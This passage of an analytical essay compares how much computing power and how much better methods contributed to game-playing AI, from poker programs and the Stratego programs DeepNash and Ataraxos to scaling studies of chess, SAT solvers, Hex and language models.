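Researchers at the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague built DeepStack, which Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues describe in *DeepStack* (2017). In late 2016 it played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against 33 professionals. Eleven finished the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin. It worked out a new strategy at each decision, looking only a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate what every possible hand would then be worth. Preparing the training examples took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 175 years and one GPU running for half a year. During play, DeepStack needed one gaming graphics card.

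Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four leading specialists in heads-up no-limit poker over 120,000 hands in January 2017. It first computed a rough strategy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out situations in more detail as they arose in play. Overnight it repaired weaknesses that the professionals had found. The computation ran on Bridges, a publicly funded supercomputer in Pittsburgh. In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm put the total at about 25 million core-hours, more than half of which went to experiments and evaluation.

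Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Brown by then worked at Facebook, which took part in the project, but Pluribus hardly needed a rich company's hardware. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours. They estimated that this would cost $144 at the cheapest cloud rates. At the same price per core-hour, all the work on Libratus would cost about $290,000, and DeepStack's 175 core-years about $18,000.

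Libratus used nearly a thousand times as many core-hours as Pluribus, even excluding those spent on experiments. Nearly all of the reduction came from better methods, since chips did not improve a thousandfold in two years. The main improvement was a way to search a few moves ahead without calculating to the end of the hand.

It is less clear that the universities beat anyone with more money. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, co-wrote a paper on a self-play method for poker in 2016, but there is no public record of a large laboratory assigning a team like AlphaGo's to the game. Universities had studied poker for years and led a domain that richer organisations mostly did not work on. Libratus also shows that a university can sometimes get a lot of computing power without paying for it.

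### DeepMind's attempt at Stratego

Stratego is a better test because DeepMind did spend heavily on it. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can't see what an opposing piece is until it fights one of theirs. Both players then see the two pieces, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Players bluff by moving a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

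The best poker methods consider every hand an opponent might hold. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. No realistic budget would be enough to scale those poker methods up to Stratego.

DeepMind's program, DeepNash, learned from self-play without searching ahead. Ordinary self-play often fails in such games because the strategies go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that mostly plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then learns scissors, and eventually returns to rock. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, prevented this by changing the reward during training to

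r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(b) / π′_ref(b))

Here r is the game's own reward, π(a) is the probability the player gives to its chosen move, and π_ref(a) is the probability that a fixed reference strategy gives to the same move. The terms with a prime are the opponent's, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment lowers a player's reward for choosing a move that it plays more often than its reference strategy does, which makes learning converge instead of cycling. The resulting strategy is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so it becomes the next reference and the process repeats.

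Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both show heads half the time. With a reference strategy of 99.9% heads and η = 0.2, the first round settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Later rounds move closer to 50%.

For Stratego, DeepMind applied this with a large neural network on 1,024 TPU nodes, using 768 to train the network and 256 to generate games. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, helped find weaknesses. DeepMind also added rules for use in play, such as discarding moves with a probability below 3%.

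In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, which Perolat and colleagues call by far the largest online platform for Stratego. It placed third both for that year and of all time. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, reply that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. They have an interest in playing down DeepNash's result, but a later test supports them. DeepNash proved to be an expert but not superhuman player at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

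### How Ataraxos beat the best human player

Sokota and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Stanford and MIT built the Stratego program Ataraxos. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he had time to look for a weakness. He also earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

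The first part of Ataraxos is a *policy–value network*, which has the same two outputs as AlphaZero's. A separate network arranges the pieces at the start. Both learn from self-play, starting with no human games. At each round of training, the program adjusts its policy π to increase, approximately,

E[q] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

where E[q] is the expected value of the chosen moves. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, ρ is a policy that moves at random, and π_old is the program's policy before the update. (Here η is the step size, and has nothing to do with the η in DeepNash's reward.) The term with α pulls the program towards random play, which keeps it from becoming predictable. The last term keeps the new policy close to the old one, and a small η allows only small changes.

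Ataraxos reduces α and the size of its updates together. Early on, a strong pull towards randomness prevents circling, so the program can take large steps and improve quickly. Later, the same pull would prevent it from playing well, because the best strategy is not random. But large steps with a weak pull would start the circling again, so the steps have to shrink too. In the published settings, both fell by a factor of 20 to 25 over about 42,000 rounds. The pull on the move network fell from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, fell from 0.0001 to 0.000005.

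Sokota and colleagues compare the pull to a reserve of energy. The program remained weak when they reduced the pull too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, then became predictable and stopped learning.

The second part, a *belief network*, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. It can learn this from self-play because the computer has a record of where every piece was.

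The third part is the *search*. Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network and plays out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long. It averages the network's verdicts on the final positions to get a value q for each candidate move. It then chooses each move with a probability proportional to

(e^q × ρ^α × π^β)^(1/(α+β))

with α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. This is one more training step, applied only to the current decision. Suppose that ρ and π each treat two moves as equally likely, and that the search rates one of them 0.01 higher on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Ataraxos will then choose the better move about 61% of the time. If the difference is 0.1, it will choose it about 99% of the time.

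Search added about 120 Elo points to the network. When Sokota and colleagues let the search ignore the network's own policy, by setting β to zero, the program became about 360 points weaker than with no search. It had learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share. This suggests that more search alone would not have fixed DeepNash.

### Pricing the two Stratego programs

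| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,024 third-generation TPU nodes | 16 H100 GPUs, then 4 for the belief network |
| Time | 2–3 months | 7 days, then 4 days |
| Chip-hours | 1.5–2.2 million | 3,072 |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |

Ataraxos therefore cost about 500 times less to train than DeepNash. The DeepNash estimate is less certain, because the training time and chip type come from one author's memory. It also implies a price of about $2 per node-hour, so DeepNash cost more than estimated if each node was a machine with several chips. Both figures exclude the experiments before the final training runs.

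Cheaper computation explains only a small part of the difference. By the manufacturers' ratings, an H100 does about eight times as many operations per second as a third-generation TPU (989 trillion against 123 trillion). At these prices it costs about 30% more per hour, so it does about six times as much computation per dollar. If both groups had used the same chips, DeepMind would still have used 60 to 90 times as much computing capacity.

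**Learning from fewer examples** can account for all of that remaining gap. Ataraxos played about 34 times fewer games and trained on at least 100 times fewer examples. Some of this saving came from a filter that skipped moves that made little difference to the expected result, leaving at most a quarter of the program's moves for training. The filter cut the time for each round by a factor of about 2.5 and also made the final program stronger, though Sokota and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

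They say the core innovation was to coordinate the pull towards randomness with the size of the updates. Their ablations support its importance, since holding either one constant made a clear difference to the program's strength. But they did not retune the other settings for each ablation, and nobody has trained DeepNash's algorithm with Ataraxos's network and simulator. It is therefore unclear exactly how much of the saving came from the learning rule, the network design and good settings.

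**Fast simulation** made the project possible on university hardware, but it explains less of the reduction in computing than one might expect. Sokota and colleagues wrote a GPU simulator and aimed for about 10 million moves per second. At that speed, one GPU could simulate all 208 billion moves of the training run in under six hours, but the run took a week because choosing moves and training the networks took much longer. DeepNash used only a quarter of its nodes to generate games, so even instant simulation would have left most of its computing needs unchanged.

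**Experience from large laboratories** is harder to measure. Sokota worked out the learning rule in a 2023 paper whose co-authors included Marc Lanctot, who worked on DeepNash, and Brown, who worked on Libratus and Pluribus. Brown and David Wu, the creator of KataGo, were co-authors of the 2024 paper on which the search is based. Hengyuan Hu, another member of the Ataraxos team, had published a belief network for the card game Hanabi with Facebook researchers in 2021. DeepMind had published the idea of using regularisation in this way before Sokota developed his version.

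Expertise also moved from universities to DeepMind. Neil Burch, who had worked on DeepStack, and Thomas Anthony, who had published Expert Iteration at University College London, both co-authored DeepNash. DeepMind therefore had specialists in both hidden information and self-play, as well as the hardware. The team behind Ataraxos was small and had a modest computing budget, but its members belonged to the same research community as DeepMind's researchers.

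This is the clearest case so far of a small group reaching a new level first. DeepMind had spent about 500 times as much and fallen short, which is hard to explain if spending decides who leads. The result fits better with the view that a new method wins when its advantage exceeds the gap in budgets. However, DeepMind did not respond by improving DeepNash, and when Sokota and colleagues asked for a match, it replied that the program's code no longer worked. The case therefore can't show how long a university would keep its lead if a rich rival adopted the new method and spent millions on it.

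### The same method in other games

Success in Stratego alone might have come from lucky settings, so Sokota and colleagues used the same design in three other games, though they adjusted the settings for each.

| Game | Hardware for the final training run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage Stratego (8 pieces a side) | 4 H100s for 12 days, then 1 for 2 days | 1,200 |
| Dou dizhu | 4 H100s for 2 days and 8 hours | 224 |
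| Hanabi, each version | 1 L40 GPU for 3 days | 72 |

At the price they used for Stratego, the Barrage program would cost about $3,100 and the dou dizhu program about $600.

In Barrage, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. Its narrowest win was against Niemeijer, whom it beat 26 to 21 with 3 draws when it played without search. With search, it beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style.

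Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. A perfect score is 25. Ataraxos set new records for two, three, four and five players. Search helped most with five players, where it raised the share of perfect games from 27% to 58%. The two-player record took about a hundredth of the computation used for the previous one. Sokota and colleagues reused the network designs from Hu's earlier work, so a better network design doesn't explain the reduction.

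Dou dizhu is a popular Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third. Ataraxos beat both PerfectDou, previously the strongest program, and its predecessor DouZero. All these results suggest that Ataraxos's method was a general advance rather than a trick that suits one game. They are weaker evidence about competition with rich organisations, because it is unclear how much anyone else was willing to spend on these games.

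### Generals.io on four GPUs

Other researchers have already used some of these ideas. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) built a program for an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. They trained it for seven days on four GPUs, or 672 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,750 at the hourly price used for Ataraxos. Lisý and Schmid, who are based in Prague, had both worked on DeepStack.

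The program was first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the game's public site and won 82% of its games against humans. It beat the two highest-rated players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Part of its lead may come from speed, because each turn lasts only half a second and a person can easily miss the best move. But it also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, a bot that used hand-written rules and played at computer speed.

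An earlier program by Straka and Schmid reached the top 25. It had learned from human games, received extra rewards that its designers had chosen, and trained as one of a group of three. The 2026 program used none of these aids and learned only from wins and losses in games against itself. At the beginning of training, it still needed the two bases to start close together so that random play would sometimes produce a win.

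Straka and colleagues compared programs trained with and without the extra rewards. Those trained with them led by 150 Elo points on average after 24 hours, but by only 90 after 48 hours. The shrinking lead resembles Sutton's prediction about built-in human knowledge, though here the computation cost only a few thousand dollars.

Two techniques from Ataraxos also helped. Averaging the network's settings over recent rounds of training made the program 65 points stronger on average after the early stages. Training only on the moves that mattered most made it 150 to 250 points stronger after 24 hours, mainly because keeping a quarter of the examples allowed twice as many rounds in a day. For the same number of simulated turns, this filter made no consistent difference.

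Straka and colleagues also wrote a new simulator. Better software made it 78 times as fast as the old one on the same processors. Moving it to a GPU, which anyone can rent, made it another 63 times as fast, bringing it to 42.8 million turns per second. Together, these gains let four GPUs generate the training experience that would once have needed a large cluster.

### Insight or careful tuning?

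Ataraxos and the Generals.io program both use policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of moves that turn out better than expected. The idea is old, and OpenAI published the popular version, PPO, in 2017. Researchers widely believed that these methods failed in games with hidden information, so they developed more complicated alternatives. Some of these train against a growing collection of past opponents, and others adapt the algorithms that had worked in poker.

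Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They measured each program's exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent could win against it, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. This is a fairer measure than matches between programs, because in games with hidden information program A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in games of limited size, so the team chose five, including a form of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves.

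Across 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods, including the learning algorithm behind DeepNash, failed to beat PPO and two similar generic methods. The comparison took about 345,000 CPU-hours, which would cost around $4,000 at the rate Brown and Sandholm paid for Pluribus.

Four of the six people who wrote the Ataraxos paper are in the group and have a stake in the answer, but the group published its code and the results of every run. The games are also far smaller than Stratego, though the Ataraxos and Generals.io results suggest that the finding holds in larger games too.

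This seems to favour engineering. PPO had been public for years, so any laboratory could have used it, but it needed good settings. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers used PPO mainly as a baseline for their own methods to beat, expected it to fail and did not tune it carefully. They also note that games with hidden information need a stronger push towards randomness than most other problems, so researchers tuning PPO in the usual range could easily have missed the settings that work.

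But researchers had to know which numbers to try. Sokota's theoretical work showed why the push towards randomness should be strong and how it relates to the size of the updates. Rivals lacked that understanding, so it counts as an insight, even though applying it means changing only a few numbers. After publication, choosing those numbers is an engineering task. The Generals.io program, for example, uses nearly the same learning-rate formula as Ataraxos, with the same upper and lower limits.

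Those exact numbers may not matter much. Straka and colleagues tried three pairs of schedules for reducing the learning rate and the push towards randomness, and the resulting agents were similarly strong. They suspect that the range of values matters more than the shape of the curve. They trained only once with each pair, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that followers will need less tuning than Sokota's group did.

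### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Small groups have done much less in large commercial video games. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a five-against-five team game, in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that they trained it over ten months. Updating its network took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, excluding the machines that ran the game. OpenAI Five used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trained partly against its own past versions and received extra rewards that people had designed.

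DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It trained first on human games and then as a league of 12 programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. Each program used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, for a total of about 405,000 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour implied by the DeepNash estimate, this would have cost about $800,000, again excluding the machines that ran the game.

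Better methods soon reduced the amount of computing OpenAI needed. Berner and colleagues trained a second version from scratch, using settings they had arrived at during the first run. Training took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original amount, and the new version won more than 98% of its games against the first. OpenAI could do this because it had already done the computing needed to find those settings.

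Cheaper chips have since reduced the cost further. If H100s ran at 40% of their rated speed, the original 770 petaflop/s-days would take about 47,000 chip-hours, or roughly $120,000 at the price Sokota and colleagues paid. The second version would cost about $24,000, and a well-funded university group could afford either.

Running the game is the larger obstacle. In 2018 OpenAI was using 128,000 processor cores to play Dota 2. At the very low price that Brown and Sandholm give for Pluribus, they would still cost about $36,000 a day. Stratego and Generals.io have simple rules, so researchers could rewrite them to run on a GPU. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are large commercial programs, which are harder for outsiders to rewrite. Learning from 34 times fewer games, as Ataraxos did, would help, but no one has shown that this saving carries over to Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

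SCC, a StarCraft II program from the Chinese company inspir.ai, is the closest a smaller organisation has come to matching DeepMind's AlphaStar. Its developers report in *SCC: An Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent Mastering the Game of StarCraft II* (2021) that it used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation and beat top professionals at a live event. However, SCC did not play AlphaStar, and its developers came after DeepMind and could learn from its paper. There is no public record of a small group matching OpenAI Five at Dota 2.

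## Measuring how much progress comes from computing power

Ataraxos outperformed DeepNash on about a five-hundredth of the budget, but people who think compute decides who leads can cite AlphaGo or OpenAI Five. Statistical studies depend less on the choice of example because they cover many systems, but most measure progress over time and only a few compare organisations.

### Five domains over several decades

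Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each domain they fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

where b is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. If R² is 1, every point lies on the line. If it is 0, knowing the computing power does not help to predict performance.

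| Domain | Data | Gain per tenfold increase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo | 0.88 |
| Go | 104 programs since 1990 | 246 Elo | 0.49 |
| Weather | US temperature forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead, 18–22 observations each | Error falls by 0.30–0.36 °F | 0.73–0.94 |
| Protein folding | 5 programs from the CASP contests | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 |
| Oil exploration | BP's offshore wells, 33 observations | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 0.85 |

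From these values of R², Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49–94% of the improvement. They had much less evidence for some domains than for others. They reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five programs. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped three because their records had too few data points or implausible jumps. The result for the remaining company, BP, depends on an adjustment for wells getting harder to find every year.

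When performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, each equal gain needs a larger increase in computing power than the last. In chess, another 100 Elo points take about 2.6 times as much computing power, and another 1,000 points take about 14,000 times as much. Cutting the error of a three-day temperature forecast by one degree Fahrenheit takes about 1,000 times as much. Progress could still look steady because computing power also grew exponentially, by 38% a year in chess and 95% in Go. Falling chip prices made much of that growth affordable. If they stop falling, Thompson and colleagues expect the cost of each improvement to rise in proportion to the computing power it needs. In chess, hardware costs peaked with Deep Blue in 1996–97 and have fallen since, even though programs kept getting stronger.

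R² does not measure how much of the improvement computing power caused. Suppose that every seven years chess programmers get ten times as much computing power, which adds 120 Elo points, and also find better methods, which add another 120. Every program will lie on a line that rises 240 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and R² will be 1, although half the improvement came from methods. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the hardware. Their measure of chess computing power adds to the problem because it counts positions examined per second, so faster code is recorded as more computing power.

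They defend a causal reading by noting that engineers test whether more computing power helps before they pay for it. The US weather agency NOAA, for example, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show that a tenfold increase would have added 242 Elo points to a chess program whose method stayed the same.

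To reduce the problem of shared trends, Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in performance with changes in computing power. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase was still 209 points, but R² fell from 0.49 to 0.24. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points and R² to 0.03. The three-day weather forecasts still showed a clear relationship, but those for four to seven days did not. This test is harsh because programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine. Still, the chess result leaves little support for the original figure of 88%.

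Their appendix includes a cleaner test from Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that runs on volunteers' computers. A tenfold increase in computing power for one method improved its predictions for the hardest proteins by 3% according to the paper's text, or by 0.3 points out of 100 according to its table. Either figure is well below the 6.7 points in the historical comparison. Rosetta's method may have scaled badly, but the gap suggests that much of the historical gain came from new methods that arrived at the same time as bigger computers.

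### Old programs on new computers

Earlier estimates attributed more of the progress to methods. A 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, claimed that better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, however, Grace (2013) found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which would mean that hardware accounted for between half and two-thirds of the total.

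MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* lists Grace's domains as chess and Go, SAT logic problems, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (a type of optimisation), and some forms of machine learning. Grace warns that the data are often noisy. The choice of domains may also overstate algorithmic progress. AI Impacts, a research group that summarises her findings, notes that people drew attention to mixed integer programming after it had improved, and that progress on other optimisation problems was less consistent.

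Running a program on hardware from another period separates the effects of hardware and software more directly. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) describes such a test with Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions. With its computing power cut to the level of a 1997 PC, it still reached about 3,000. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 running on a PC available in 1994 would have matched Kasparov, three years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer. By this estimate, better software had the same effect as 100 to 1,000 times more computing power. Stockfish 8 predates NNUE, so the test leaves out the improvement that this small neural network later brought.

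Testing a modern program on an old computer is only half of the experiment, because an old program might gain much less from a modern computer. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 in 2021 for a convincing experiment on this question. Published ratings could not settle it, because they did not separate the effects of software and hardware. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* notes that one leading rating list had no old program running on a modern machine. Its rating for Fritz 5.32, from 1997, came from a Pentium 90, so comparing Fritz with a recent program on that list would mean comparing both the methods and the computers.

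*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares old and new SAT-solvers on old and new computers. A SAT-solver looks for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 each had up to 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. The table shows how many problems the solvers in each group solved on average.

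| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did somewhat better than old solvers on the new one, but the two combinations tied at 124 problems when Fichte and colleagues counted every problem that at least one solver in a group could solve. They conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

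The table also shows why it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. Compared with running the old solvers on the old computer, upgrading only the computer adds 27 solved problems, upgrading only the solvers adds 41, and upgrading both adds 138, which is 70 more than the separate gains combined. If the computer upgrade comes first, hardware gets credit for 27 of the 138 problems, or 20%. If the solver upgrade comes first, hardware gets credit for the remaining 97, or 70%. Neither order is more correct. A common compromise, the *Shapley value*, averages over the possible orders and gives hardware about 45%. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but the 70 extra problems required both upgrades.

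Some solvers gained much more from newer hardware than others. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer. On the old one it solved 77, fewer than either of the other new solvers, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is part of the reason. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware improvements barely helped it. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

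Fichte and colleagues could only use problems that fit in the 1999 computer's memory, which ruled out some recent competition problems. Their results therefore probably understate how much modern hardware contributes.

### More compute with the same method

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) kept the method fixed and varied only the compute and the difficulty of the game. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different depths and widths, for different lengths of time, to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He could measure their strength against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

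Once a program had begun to improve on random play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the program approached perfect play. Doubling the compute therefore added about 150 points. That gives an expected score of about 70% against the program with less compute, which Jones rounds to winning two-thirds of the time. He compares this to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Perhaps a Hex program collects strategies in proportion to its compute and the player with the better strategy wins, but Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

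Each increase in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Results from small boards predicted those on larger boards well, so a group could estimate the cost of a large project before paying for it. Strength also rose smoothly, without the jumps that might occur if a program suddenly discovered a key idea. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

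Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. A university with a tenth of a laboratory's training compute could therefore match its program by searching 15 times as many positions before each move. Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, and if the same ratio held over that whole range, search could make up for at most about a 200-fold shortfall in training. The university would also have to run the extra search in every game, whereas the laboratory does its extra training only once.

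These experiments show how much compute helps when everyone uses the same method. In Hex, the group with more compute should win until both groups can play perfectly. One gaming graphics card can reach that level on the 9×9 board in under three hours. The experiments don't show how much a better method would change the result. If a method like KataGo's helped in Hex as much as 50 times more compute, it would add about 850 Elo points.

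### 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closer to comparing organisations. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends on the model's release date and measures progress that all developers shared. The term ν depends on which developer made the model, and ε is what remains for the individual model. The left side is the *log-odds* of the score, which is 0 when the score is 50%. Equal steps in log-odds produce smaller and smaller gains in the score as it nears 100%.

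They found that β was 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%, or a score of 90% to about 95%. This also lets them convert a developer's advantage into compute. A developer effect of ν is worth as much as multiplying the training compute by

M = 10^(ν / 0.789)

For DeepSeek, ν was 0.282. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is about 2.3. DeepSeek therefore got the score a typical small developer would have got with about 2.3 times as much compute. The table gives the same conversion for the other large developers.

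| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. One standard error either side of OpenAI's effect gives a compute factor from 1.4 to 79, and DeepSeek's advantage over small developers is not statistically significant. For many closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's compute estimates. Leaving those models out did not change the main pattern.

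OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the highest-scoring model, although Nvidia and Microsoft had the largest efficiency factors. An efficient developer can therefore be behind if it trains smaller models. Part of the measured efficiency may also come from distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Mertens and colleagues count distillation as a developer's own technology. Their formula for compute includes only the size of the finished model and the amount of text it trained on, so it leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

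To see what drove the best scores, the researchers compared Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the developers added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its time, which subtracted 1.3. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier.

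That is strong evidence that nobody reached GPT-4.5's level in this period without a great deal of compute. It is weaker evidence about how rivals compare, because the two models come from different years as well as different companies. The 88% figure therefore does not mean that compute explains 88% of OpenAI's lead over Google or Anthropic in early 2025.

Methods mattered much more for models that used little compute. Among the large developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell about 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developers' own techniques contributing about equally. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.

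Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. That spread is wider than most of the differences between developers, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how well it used its compute. Some of the spread probably comes from fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model. On the study's main leaderboard, 770 models derive from 211 base models, and an adapted version often has the same recorded compute as the original.

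### A narrower test, and how games differ

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems that was the closest in their data to a narrow domain. Compute's share of the best model's performance fell slightly over the period, from 75% to 73%, instead of rising. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on the broader test, and the spread within companies grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers specifically targeted mathematics. If so, good methods may matter more when an organisation concentrates on one task, although compute still accounted for most of the best model's performance.

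Games could give a very different answer from language models, mainly because the competitors differ in other ways. Nearly all developers of language models use some form of the transformer, but a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. When compute varies a thousandfold and the efficiency of methods perhaps tenfold, compute will explain most of the differences between models. In Stratego, the stronger program used a better method and needed hundreds of times less compute.

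The source of the data matters too. Go programs generate their data through self-play, whereas language-model developers have to find more text as their models grow. The study also covers little about test-time compute, which most game programs rely on. Mertens and colleagues left out ten "reasoning" models, which do extra computation before they answer, because the data covered only training compute. When these models were included, frontier progress depended somewhat less on training compute, which was still the largest factor.

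### Methods that pay only at large scale

All of these compute factors assume that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same amount at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, gives evidence that this assumption is wrong for language models. They started with an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and in combination, they could explain less than a tenfold gain.

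Together, the improvements they tested were worth a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate factors. In Wu's ablations of KataGo, the product was about 9, well below the measured saving of about 50. Multiplying the results of separate ablations can therefore overstate or understate what a whole method is worth.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending both curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following estimate.

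| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between a larger network and more data | 3.7-fold |
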